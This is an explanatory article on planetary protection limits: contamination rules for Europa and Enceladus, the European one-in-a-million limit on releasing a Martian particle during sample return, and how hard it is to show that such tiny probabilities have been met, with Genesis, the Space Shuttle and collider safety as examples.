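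COSPAR expects the first test to be very difficult for missions to Europa and Enceladus, because both moons may have water near the surface. Clipper's 3.3 in 100,000 seems to pass, but it might not under the worst-case assumptions the policy requires about the speed and angle of impact, since DiNicola lists shallow impacts among the main drivers of that result. Clipper does not have to take the test, because the policy exempts missions that are under way or far advanced in development.

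The biggest change is that the boundary is now defined by temperature instead of liquid water. COSPAR made this change because no known Earth organism can replicate below −28°C, while some brines stay liquid below −40°C but hold too little available water for life. The new boundary therefore excludes some liquids that the old one covered, but it includes solid ice that is warm enough. Because ice shells get warmer with depth, debris will usually cross the boundary before it reaches an ocean. Brief warming from a landing or crash doesn't count unless it opens a connection to warmer places below.

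The policy effectively sets the probability of growth (Pg) to zero below −28°C. Above that temperature, the limit applies to the arrival of a living organism, but COSPAR still lists "proliferation" among the factors that a project should address. A project could therefore assume that every organism that arrives will grow, as JPL did when it treated Europa's subsurface as habitable, or argue that the probability of growth is one in a million, as the task group did in 2000. The policy asks for conservative estimates but gives no value for Pg, so the old ambiguity about growth remains.

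The 1,000-year period also determines the status of moons. COSPAR cites a study which found that debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach warm enough ice inside Ganymede, another moon of Jupiter. That is why the European orbiter JUICE qualified for Category II there, and why NASA, as of 2021, planned to end Clipper's mission by deliberately crashing it into Ganymede. A 10,000-year period would have weakened the case for both.

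Because the 1,000-year period ends on a fixed date, unlike the period for Mars, later missions have less time to contaminate anything. By Clipper's formula, a spacecraft that crashed on Europa in 2900 could spread debris over about ten times as much area as one that crashed in 2030 and have the same calculated risk. This makes sense if biologists finish searching these oceans by 3000. If they don't, COSPAR will have to extend the period, and debris from spacecraft that met the limit will still be on these moons.

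## Mars sample return: a one-in-a-million limit on releasing a particle

The limits for Mars and the icy moons protect other worlds from Earth, but European rules also limit the risk from material brought back from Mars. ECSS's *Planetary protection* (2019), a standard that ESA, national space agencies and European industry maintain together, requires that the probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle into Earth's environment be no higher than one in a million for the first 100 years after launch from Mars. This is a hundredth of the limit for Europa, and it applies even though the particle would probably contain nothing alive. The rule covers particles 0.01 micrometres or more in diameter, and the smallest of these are about 1/7,000 the width of a human hair.

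"Particle" here includes pieces of spacecraft hardware that have touched Martian material, such as flakes of paint. The standard also allows a project to tolerate the release of a single particle of up to 0.05 µm if containing particles of 0.01 µm would make its containment less reliable overall. The project must first show that it cannot contain smaller particles at reasonable cost, and independent experts must review the case.

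The one-in-a-million limit applies over 100 years and comes from the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012). Read literally, it covers the time the samples spend in a laboratory as well as the flight home. The flight takes about two years, so the samples would spend nearly all of the period in the laboratory unless scientists sterilised them or showed that they were safe. A laboratory that kept them for the whole century would have to hold its risk of a leak to about one in 100 million per year. The report's study group thought the most likely cause of a release was human error or a deliberate act in the laboratory.

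### How the particle shrank from 0.2 to 0.01 micrometres

The limit began as a NASA draft. In June 1999 John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer, wrote to JPL about a sample return mission that NASA might fly with the French space agency. His draft required the chance of releasing an unsterilised particle 0.2 µm or larger to be less than one in a million.

Engineers could design for a limit on particle size and check it from a distance. The alternative was a gas-tight seal, which they would have to monitor all the way home, and critical sensors are often less reliable than what they monitor. Rummel took the 0.2 µm limit from laboratory practice, where microbiologists treated air or liquid as sterile once it had passed through a filter of that size. A National Academies workshop report from the same year supported his choice, estimating the smallest free-living cell at 0.25 ±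 0.05 µm.

A cell's minimum size depends on how many genes it needs. A cell 0.05 µm across would have room for about eight, while 250 are enough for a cell that gets some of its nutrients from neighbours. The European Science Foundation's group calculated that a cell with 250 genes would have to be about 0.11 µm across if DNA filled half of it, or 0.14 µm with water added. A cell that lives on carbon dioxide needs about 750 genes, but tripling the genes raises the 0.11 µm diameter only to 0.16 µm, because volume grows with the cube of the diameter.

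By 2011, when ESA asked the group to review the limit, microbiologists had found many organisms that could pass through Rummel's filter. Some bacteria from Greenland ice had even passed through a 0.1 µm filter. The group also considered viruses and gene transfer agents, neither of which can reproduce alone. Gene transfer agents resemble small viruses and carry random pieces of one microbe's DNA into another.

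| Smallest known examples | Size |
|---|---|
| Virus (a circovirus of pigs) | 0.017 µm |
| Gene transfer agents | 0.03 to 0.08 µm |
| Parasitic bacteria (*Mycoplasma*) | 0.1 to 0.2 µm |
| Free-living bacterium (*Pelagibacter ubique*, from the ocean) | 0.12 to 0.2 µm wide, 0.37 to 0.84 µm long |

A limit of 0.05 µm would have been enough for free-living cells alone, since it is less than half the width of the narrowest such cell. The group set the limit five times lower, at 0.01 µm, to cover viruses and gene transfer agents too, although it considered the risk from these almost negligible and far lower than the risk from cells. A Martian virus would need either an Earth cell that it happened to fit or a living Martian host in the same sample.

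This also explains the exception in the standard. A project that uses the exception gives up some protection against viruses but should still stop every cell. The group called the release of even one particle larger than 0.05 µm unacceptable "under any circumstance". No engineer can guarantee that such a release will never happen, and the one-in-a-million limit itself allows a small chance of it. The phrase makes more sense as a design rule that forbids planning for larger particles to escape.

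### The reasons for one in a million

The one-in-a-million probability has no basis comparable to the microbiology behind the particle size. According to the European Science Foundation, Rummel chose it as a starting point because the public and governments already widely accepted the figure, and because it was strict enough to show how containment would affect the mission's design and cost. A number chosen for the second reason might well have changed once engineers knew the cost.

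The group kept the one-in-a-million limit after finding the same figure in rules on subjects ranging from drinking water to surgical instruments, although it also found the figure "almost impossible" to justify. Rummel was a member of the group, so its support for his number is not fully independent. Hall's double role in 1964 similarly makes the agreement between NASA and COSPAR less independent.

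The group had more to say about caution in general. It compared four versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious possible harm before science has settled how likely it is:

- Uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The group thought this too weak, because neither the public nor politicians would accept a mission without controls.
- Exposure must stay below the level known to be harmless. Nobody knows such a level for Martian organisms.
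- The operator must use the best available technology.
- The activity is forbidden unless its backers show that it poses no appreciable risk. This would have cancelled the mission.

The group recommended the third version, which requires the best containment at a reasonable cost. By itself, this would allow whatever risk remained with the best technology. The one-in-a-million limit is a backstop, since engineers who cannot meet it with existing technology have to develop something better. That is a good reason to have a limit, but it would equally support a limit of one in 100,000.

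### Why the limit stops at release

A particle that escapes does no harm unless several other things happen. It must carry a living organism, which must survive on Earth, reproduce and spread, then make other organisms ill or crowd them out. In simplified form:

P(harm) = P(release) × P(organism in the particle, given release) × P(it survives and spreads, given both) × P(damage, given all three)

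Engineers can estimate the first factor from the design and failure records. The European Science Foundation's group thought nobody could properly estimate the others while scientists did not know whether Mars had life. It therefore called one in a million a "level of assurance", meaning a factor that reduces an unknown risk, rather than an acceptable risk.

The group compared this with Ulysses, a solar probe that carried plutonium. Reviewers had calculated that an accident would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by at most 1.5 in a million. If the chance of such an accident was one in 100,000, the added risk was at most 1.5 in 100 billion. Nobody has an equivalent estimate of the harm that releasing a particle from Mars would cause. Simulations of an outbreak from a Boston laboratory show what data such an estimate would require. They put the chance that a worker infected with SARS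 would start an outbreak of at least 100 cases at 8.8 percent, using the disease's incubation period, fatality rate and routes of transmission.

Because the limit covers only the chance of release, people with very different views about what would happen afterward can accept it. Suppose one biologist puts the chance of serious damage after a release at one in a billion, and another puts it at one in a hundred. For a mission that just meets the limit, the first would estimate the total risk at 10⁻¹⁵ and the second at 10⁻⁸. If the damage were the death of all eight billion people, a risk of 10⁻⁸ would mean 80 expected deaths. The second biologist might want a stricter limit and the first might see no need for one, and the rule doesn't help decide between them.

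ECSS classifies a release as "catastrophic", its most severe class of accident. According to a note, this is a precaution, and nobody expects a catastrophe. In ESA's handbook, Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich report a general consensus among scientists that releasing one or more such particles would not have catastrophic consequences.

Phobos and Deimos, the moons of Mars, may hold debris that impacts blasted off the planet. *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (2019), a two-part study connected with a planned Japanese mission, describes one in a million as the limit on the chance that a returned sample *contains* an unsterilised particle, rather than the chance of releasing one. The second part uses this limit to decide whether a mission needs containment. It finds that a mission could bring back 100 grams without containment if it dug no deeper than about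 5 cm on Phobos or 3 cm on Deimos.

Using the same one-in-a-million limit for the chance that a sample contains a microbe and the chance that containment fails creates a sharp jump in risk. A sample with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of containing a microbe would need no containment. A sample with a 2-in-a-million chance would need containment that fails at most once in a million cases, which cuts the chance of a microbe escaping to about 2 in a trillion. The first sample would therefore be about 450,000 times as likely to release a microbe, even though the two have similar chances of containing one.

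### What NASA uses instead

NASA drafted the limit but does not seem to have made it a binding requirement. *Mars Sample Return Backward Contamination* (Walter, Rettberg and colleagues, 2013), a conference paper by members of the European group, calls Rummel's text a guideline. NASA's *The Safety of Mars Sample Return* (2022) describes the chance of a biological hazard as extremely low and gives no limit. Later NASA slides state the rule in words: a mission must keep the material in high containment until someone has sterilised it or assessed its safety.

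The Mars Sample Return programme used an assurance case to show that a design satisfies this rule. An assurance case is an argument that breaks a general claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance* (Clement, 2025) presents this as the programme's most recent way of demonstrating "sufficient safety". For example, the general claim might be that the samples stay contained during landing. One smaller claim would be that the inner vessel survives the impact, which might be supported by drop tests and computer models.

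Probabilities can still be part of the evidence. Three papers that NASA (2026) lists as planned concern reliability under "extreme risk constraints", the division of probabilities among structural parts of the entry capsule, and damage from micrometeoroids. NASA's engineers therefore still set numerical targets, so one in a million may have survived as a design goal. An assurance case has the advantage of including evidence that can't be reduced to a probability. However, two reviewers can disagree about whether the same argument is good enough, and because the rule is written in words, they have no figure to settle the disagreement.

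The final decision in the United States is political. A presidential directive requires the White House science office to review a sample return mission, and the Executive Office of the President must authorise it if its effects could be especially serious or long-lasting.

### Breaking the chain of contact with Mars

Engineers call their general strategy "breaking the chain", meaning nothing that has touched Mars should reach Earth unless they have sealed it in or sterilised it. The 2022 plan for the joint NASA and ESA campaign describes how this would work.

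The Perseverance rover's sample tubes would go into a container the size of a volleyball. An enclosure would keep dust off the container on the surface of Mars and open only when a tube went in. A rocket would carry the container into Mars orbit, where ESA's Earth Return Orbiter would catch it. Equipment aboard the orbiter would seal the container inside a first vessel and heat the seam to destroy any biological material in the dust caught there. The sealed vessel would then move into a clean chamber, where a second vessel would enclose it. The orbiter would drop much of the dusty capture equipment before leaving Mars.

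On the way home, a shield would protect the entry capsule from micrometeoroids, and the orbiter would follow a path that misses Earth. Controllers would wait until the last days to aim the craft at Earth and release the capsule, so if they lost contact before then, the whole craft would fly past. After the release, the orbiter would turn away into an orbit around the Sun that avoids Earth for at least 100 years.

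The capsule would enter the atmosphere at about 43,000 km/h, experience nearly 125 times the force of gravity, and hit the ground in Utah at about 145 km/h. It has no parachute, so its safety does not depend on one opening. Recovery teams would enclose it in more layers and take it to a laboratory with the kind of containment used to study dangerous infectious diseases.

The outside of the sample container is a problem because it is exposed to Martian dust. NASA asked an independent team to examine a later plan to sterilise it with ultraviolet light. The team's report, *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment* (Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues), called the plan a major change from earlier recommendations, which relied on heat. Models predicted up to 36 milligrams of dust on the container, and the reviewers worried that grains might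 shade the microbes beneath them. They wanted an independent check of the dust model, a sensor to confirm that the lamps were working, and a backup plan in case the lamps failed.

Nagaraja and colleagues also supported tests to find a dose that reduces living microbes at least a millionfold. This is a different measure from a one-in-a-million chance of release. If the dust held a million living microbes, a millionfold reduction would leave one on average, with about a 63 percent chance that at least one survived. If it held only one, the chance of a survivor would be one in a million. How well the treatment protects depends on how many living microbes the dust held at the start, so the second vessel still matters.

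### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts with the accident that engineers want to avoid and works back to its causes. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each route, as in any PRA, and then adds the results for all the routes. ESA and NASA divided the hazards of their campaign into four groups, which the tree below also uses. All its numbers are invented.

| Route to a release | What has to go wrong | Chance, in millionths |
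|---|---|---|
| The orbiter hits Earth | Control fails on the way home (1 in 1,000), and the drifting craft hits Earth within 100 years (1 in 10,000) | 0.1 |
| Dust outside the vessels reaches Earth | Dust stays on an outer surface (1 in 1,000), and treatment misses some of it (1 in 10,000) | 0.1 |
| The vessels leak during entry or landing | The capsule lands too hard (1 in 1,000), the inner vessel breaks (1 in 100), and the outer one breaks too (1 in 50) | 0.2 |
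| Material escapes after landing | It gets past one barrier (1 in 1,000), then past the next (1 in 2,000) | 0.5 |
| Any of these | | 0.9 |

This hypothetical mission barely meets the limit. More than half of its risk arises after landing, so a tenfold reduction in the laboratory's risk would halve the total, while the same reduction in the orbiter's risk would lower the total by only a tenth.

The result depends heavily on whether one failure makes another more likely. If a blow strong enough to break the inner vessel also breaks the outer one half the time, instead of once in 50 times, the probability of release through the landing route rises from 0.2 to 5 in a million. The total becomes 5.7, almost six times the limit. A second vessel with the same material and shape may add little protection against the accident that matters most.

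*Methodology for back-contamination risk assessment for a Mars sample return mission* uses risk models to help designers weigh science against protection. It calculates the chance of releasing Martian *organisms*, so it requires an estimate of how much life a sample holds, which the European limit does not. Neither NASA nor ESA seems to have published an overall estimate of the chance that their joint campaign would release a particle.

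ESA carried out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for its orbiter, as ECSS requires. Analysts drew up the sequences of events that could lead to a release and assigned probabilities using fault trees and historical failure records. They assumed that the orbiter carried unsterilised particles and that years of radiation in space would not kill anything on it, so any part of the orbiter that entered the atmosphere counted as a release. The project used the PRA to find out where the design needed more backups and what controllers should do after losing one. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich say that it is not an attempt at "an actual quantification", because the spacecraft is too new for its failure rates to be known well.

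The project combined this with a rule that needs no probabilities: a release should require at least three independent failures. If each failure had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of all three would be one in a million. The rule cannot cover events that can cause a release by themselves, such as a broken structure or a collision with debris. For those, engineers had to rely on strong construction or on showing that the event was very unlikely.

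ESA's safety panel also hired outside engineers to examine the orbiter with a second method, because fault trees were developed for electrical and mechanical equipment and can miss accidents in a spacecraft controlled by software. In such an accident, every part may work as designed while the computer gives the wrong command.

### Letting the samples out on purpose

The one-in-a-million limit covers accidental releases, but scientists will also want to send samples to ordinary laboratories. ECSS forbids this for unsterilised material unless the planetary protection authority approves, and it sets no numerical limit for that approval. In May 2026 a team from NASA and ESA proposed a definition of a biological hazard, a three-step protocol for testing samples, and a statistical framework for judging whether they may be safe to release (*Mars sample return campaign*, 2026).

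An example with invented figures shows what a framework of this kind has to deal with. Technicians divide the material into many equal portions and test some of them with a method that never misses life. If a fraction *f* of the portions contains life, the chance that *n* tests all come back clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table gives the number of clean tests needed to make that chance small enough.

| Share of portions with life | For a 5 percent chance of missing it | For a one-in-a-million chance of missing it |
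|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 132 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,375 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 138,000 |

Tests use up material, so no team could run as many as the last row requires. A team needs fewer if it takes into account how likely life was before the tests. Suppose scientists start with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the samples contain life, and expect any life to be in one portion in a hundred. After 299 clean results, the probability of life falls to about 5 in 100,000, and after roughly 690 it reaches one in a million.

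This calculation needs an estimate of the probability of life, and the release limit was designed to avoid needing one. It also needs a test that would recognise life from another planet, and it fails if that life is concentrated in a few small clumps. Approval to release samples from containment therefore rests on weaker evidence than the containment itself. A project may have to keep the chance of losing one particle below one in a million, then release several grams on the basis of a few hundred tests. Sterilising the material first avoids most of the problem, though heat or radiation may spoil some of what scientists want to measure.

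### The 2025 review

In 2023 ESA's safety panel found that the agency needed to update the 2012 study, and the European Science Foundation did a review in 2025. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, presented the results for ESA on 15 January. The reviewers found the requirement still adequate. They kept the particle sizes of 0.01 µm and 0.05 µm and the probability of one in a million, but described the probability as "a practical convention".

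Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich repeat the phrase in ESA's handbook and expect the same number to apply to samples from other worlds that might have life. They also write that the number allows for several layers of possible failure in spacecraft, containers and entry. Rummel did not give that reason in 1999, so "practical convention" is the better description.

The reviewers mainly changed how engineers should interpret the particle size. They recommended treating it as the size of whatever might carry an organism, usually a dust grain, so how grains move through air and filters matters more than the width of the smallest cell. They also suggested using JCVI-syn3.0, a laboratory-made bacterium with very few genes, as a reference for how small a working cell can be.

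The review also considered Perseverance's samples, which Stoll reports appear to carry less risk than material from elsewhere on Mars, such as deep underground. The rover's drill reaches only a few centimetres down, where cosmic radiation is harsh. The reviewers still did not relax the requirement, because nobody could rule out dormant life in the samples. If scientists confirmed a sign of life on Mars before the samples reached Earth, the reviewers wanted the probability limit re-evaluated immediately and possibly more sterilisation.

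Evidence of life in the samples could therefore tighten the limit, but evidence against it would not loosen the limit. This is consistent with precaution, and a limit on release alone does not account for what is inside the particle. But if evidence of life is a reason for a stricter limit, evidence against it should be a reason for a looser one, unless the present limit was already too loose for an ordinary Martian sample, which the review does not argue.

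### Martian meteorites and other objections

People who consider the limit excessive usually point to meteorites, since some of the rocks that impacts blast off Mars fall to Earth. The engineer Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for human missions to Mars, has argued since the 1990s that elaborate containment makes little sense when Martian rocks already reach Earth without any. NASA cites the lack of observed harm from these meteorites as one reason to think the risk is very low, but it still plans to contain the samples.

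The argument depends on whether Martian organisms can survive the trip in a meteorite. They would have to withstand the blast that throws the rock off Mars and, in most cases, a very long time in space, whereas the sample tubes come home in about two years. Any organisms hardy enough to survive the meteorite trip have probably reached Earth many times, so a few more in a capsule would add little risk. But the meteorites' harmlessness is no evidence that more fragile organisms, which might survive only in a sealed tube, are safe.

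Even for hardy organisms, the evidence covers only harm that people would have noticed. The European Science Foundation's group pointed out that an exchange of living microbes in the distant past could have influenced evolution on both Earth and Mars. Lederberg, who had worried about contamination since 1957, noted in 1999 that a Martian microbe would lack the adaptations it needs to infect us, but that our immune systems would be unprepared for it.

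European rules already accept a form of the meteorite argument for asteroids and other small bodies. Under ECSS, a mission to one of them needs no special containment if the evidence shows that meteorites have already brought equivalent material to Earth. A rock from the surface of an asteroid may be much like a meteorite from the same place. Martian meteorites are less like the cores a rover collects, because those cores are chosen for their chance of preserving signs of life and then sealed against heat and air.

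Others think that one in a million is too weak, or that no numerical limit would be strict enough. The International Committee Against Mars Sample Return, a campaign group, has called for samples to be tested away from Earth before any are brought here. Its position is close to the strictest version of the precautionary principle. The European group rejected that version because it would have ended the mission, but that doesn't show the principle is wrong. A better reply to the committee is that small, contained samples could tell scientists whether Mars is dangerous before astronauts come home covered in its dust. The 2025 reviewers took part of the objection seriously, noting that recent pandemics may have changed how much risk the public will accept.

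Another objection is that nobody can meet the limit, or at least that nobody can show they have met it. The study of the Martian moons cites earlier work which found that a mission there had a high probability of violating the limit on unsterilised particles. For a mission with containment, it is unclear whether anyone can demonstrate so small a probability.

### Where the return plans stand

Perseverance has been collecting samples since 2021, but no spacecraft is on its way to fetch them. Eight companies answered NASA's request for cheaper and faster plans, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Mars Samples Must Be Returned To Earth*, but the agency did not choose one before the change of administration. In the debate over the 2026 budget, a House bill included $300 million for the programme. By July 2026, Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich were calling the joint campaign with NASA "former" and describing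 most of the orbiter's mission in the past tense.

China has announced a sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, for launch around 2028 and return around 2031. The European limit does not bind China. According to a 2012 summary by the European Science Foundation, COSPAR requires such missions to use sealed containers, break the chain of contact with Mars and undergo reviews at three stages of the flight, but sets no limit on the probability of release. China could therefore return the first samples from Mars without adopting the one-in-a-million limit.

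## Can anyone show that a probability is below one in a million?

Whether a numerical limit is well chosen is a separate question from whether anyone can show that a project meets it. European rules cap the chance of releasing a Martian particle at one in a million. Someone who thinks that limit is right may still doubt that an engineer could show a mission meets it.

### Three million trials without a failure

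The direct test of a limit is a long run of trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of *n* such trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three comes from setting this chance at 5 percent, for 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a probability is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. An agency that landed one capsule a day would need about 8,200 years, and any change to the design would restart the count. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

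Engineers estimate probabilities this small with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they test the parts of a system and multiply their failure probabilities. Suppose a release happens only if three barriers all fail. About 300 tests without a failure support an upper limit of one in a hundred on one barrier's probability of failure, so about 900 tests in all seem to support a limit of one in a million on the probability that all three fail.

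The saving in trials depends on the barriers failing independently. If they do, two barriers that each fail once in a thousand times will both fail about once in a million. But if one in twenty of a barrier's failures has a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both is about 1/20 × 1/1,000, or 50 in a million. Testing each barrier separately cannot reveal these common-cause failures, and ruling them out by testing the barriers together would again take three million trials.

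### How one mistake disabled Genesis's backups

In September 2004 NASA's Genesis capsule, which was bringing home samples of the solar wind, hit the Utah desert at 311 km/h because its parachutes never opened. The capsule had two electronics units, either of which could open the parachutes alone. Each unit had two small switches meant to close as the atmosphere slowed the capsule down. Both switches in a unit had to close, so that one faulty switch could not release a parachute too early.

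If each switch had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing (an invented figure), each unit would fail about two times in a thousand, and both would fail together about four times in a million. But NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* found that the design placed all four switches the wrong way round, so none of them could sense the capsule slowing down. A manufacturer may have records of how often a switch sticks, but those records don't cover design errors like this one.

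The project had several chances to catch the mistake. Engineers had planned to spin the units in a centrifuge, but the project dropped this test and instead compared the drawings with those of an earlier capsule, Stardust. The electrical engineer who compared them lacked the background to read complex mechanical drawings. Managers believed another test would check the direction of the switches, but it checked only that current could flow. An outside "Red Team" had three days for its review, and the members who looked at the electronics did not examine the design because they thought it came from Stardust.

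If three independent checks each had a one-in-ten chance of missing an error, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. On Genesis the checks were not independent, because trust in an inherited design weakened several of them at once. The planned Mars capsule has no parachute that could fail as Genesis's did, but its builders would still depend on drawings, tests and reviewers.

### The Space Shuttle's predicted and actual losses

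NASA's Space Shuttle flew often enough for its record to be compared with the predictions. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

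A short record can refute a claim that a risk is tiny, though it can't prove one. According to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*, the fleet flew 135 missions from 1981 to 2011, and two of them, or about one in 68, ended in fatal accidents. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more such accidents in 135 flights would have been just under one in a million.

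NASA managers had set aside their best evidence, the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights. They argued that figures from uncrewed rockets did not apply to a crewed vehicle. They also misread warnings. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests showed that a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so managers spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was already wrong.

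Better analysis would have helped only partly. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to calculate what the risk had been at each stage of the program. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it fell significantly only after accidents had exposed them. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report that the calculated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. At that rate, NASA should have expected about two losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one.

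Benjamin and his co-authors then excluded what people had learned from the two accidents. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found using what was known then.

They found a similar gap for nuclear power. A 1975 study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the world had three in about 15,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4 percent. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American reactors and only one of the three meltdowns happened in the United States.

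### When the analysis is less reliable than its answer

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a more general problem, using fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis gives the probability of disaster only *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

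The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. For that reader:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the reported risk were one in a trillion instead, the answer would barely change.

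One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten biomedical papers in a thousand if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Some errors are slips in calculation, like the mixture of metric and imperial units that made NASA lose a Mars orbiter in 1999, or the mistake with logarithms behind the 1964 contamination limits. Others are in the model, as when an American nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

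The other input, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate, as the collider example shows. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the probability of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers' corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year.

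The flawed argument's conclusion was therefore, if anything, too pessimistic. If the risk given a flaw is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the formula gives 2 in a billion, only twice what the report claimed. But a reader who uses the one-in-a-million figure would need to justify it without relying on the argument in doubt.

Extra uncertainty could raise or lower an estimate of one in two, but it tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

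Some claimed probabilities are far below one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number may follow correctly from the physics used to calculate it, but nobody can be that sure the physics is right.

Suppose a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) puts the chance of a release from a Mars capsule at 0.5 in a million, half the limit. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a release if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds 10 in a million, bringing the total to over ten times the limit. The same addition would equal only a tenth of a limit of one in ten thousand, so the reliability of the analysis matters more when the limit is stricter.

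### Betting on a royal flush

Where there are no test results, analysts have to ask experts, and people judge very small probabilities badly. Harrison and North thought that everyone has trouble below about one in a hundred, because few familiar events seem that unlikely. Suppose a biologist gives an event a probability of one in a million. The chance of being dealt a royal flush in five-card poker is about 1.5 in a million. To be consistent, she should prefer a bet on the royal flush to a bet on the event, but Harrison and North doubted that she would necessarily choose it.

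The poker figure is reliable because anyone can count the 4 royal flushes among the 2,598,960 possible hands. Lottery odds are reliable for the same reason. An expert on Martian microbes has no comparable set of outcomes to count.

Harrison and North suggested comparing small probabilities with those of familiar events like a royal flush, but preferred their method of splitting a problem into steps and multiplying the probabilities. The weakness of this method is that small errors multiply too. Six steps with a one in ten chance each give a combined probability of one in a million, but if the correct figure for each step is one in five, the result is 64 in a million.

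Structured expert judgement can reduce some of these errors. Experts answer separately before they discuss their answers, and give their reasons and a range as well as a best estimate. The analyst can include questions with known answers to see whose ranges are reliable. A few dozen of these questions may show that an expert's "90 percent" ranges contain the truth only half the time, but they can't show whether she is right when she estimates a probability at one in a million.

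*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger launch with decisions about AI, argues that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason to use these estimates, but not to treat them as accurate to the nearest power of ten.

### Second arguments and safety margins

A second, independent argument is the best answer to the problem of flawed analysis. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million. If the risk is one in a thousand when no argument holds, adding the second argument reduces the risk from flawed analysis from one in a million to one in a billion. But if one flaw in ten affects both arguments, that risk falls only to about one in ten million.

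The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has this layered form. It argues that any microscopic black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones that stopped inside the Earth. If both arguments fail, the long lives of dense stars still rule out black holes that grow fast enough to matter. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to prove it wrong, with several rounds of criticism. Genesis had such a team, so reviewers' time and independence matter more than their title.

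Giving a range instead of a single figure shows how much the result depends on disputed inputs, as Europa Clipper's best and worst cases did. The rule must then specify which part of the range has to meet the limit. A range also covers only the uncertainties the analyst thought of, so it would not have accounted for switches installed upside down.

Safety margins allow for risks that nobody identified. Benjamin and colleagues used the histories of rockets, reactors and other machines to suggest how large the unknown risk is compared with the known risk. The last column of the table below applies their ratios to a limit of one in a million.

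| Kind of system | Unknown risk, as a multiple of known risk | Highest calculated risk that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in a million |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | about 1 | 1 in 2 million |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 | 1 in 5 million |
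| New technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety a low priority | up to 9 | 1 in 10 million |

A first Mars capsule would not qualify for the top row. These multiples also may not hold for such small risks, since the rockets in the data failed far more often than once in a million flights. Applying a multiple means assuming that unknown risk shrinks in proportion to known risk, but in Ord and colleagues' example, the flaw adds a one-in-a-million risk however small the calculated risk is.

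### One in a million for whom, and for how long

Whether one in a million is the right limit is a separate matter. The European Science Foundation traces the figure to a 1973 notice in the US government's official journal, which treated a risk that small as "essentially zero". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then adopted it as a lifetime limit, apparently without consulting experts widely. Other regulators use the same or similar numbers for quite different things:

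| Source | Event | Limit or target | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | One person gets cancer from meat or other food from animals exposed to carcinogens | 1 in a million | Lifetime |
| Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE | One person dies | 1 in a million | Year |
| HSE | A nuclear site accident kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 at most; 1 in 10 million as the aim | Year |
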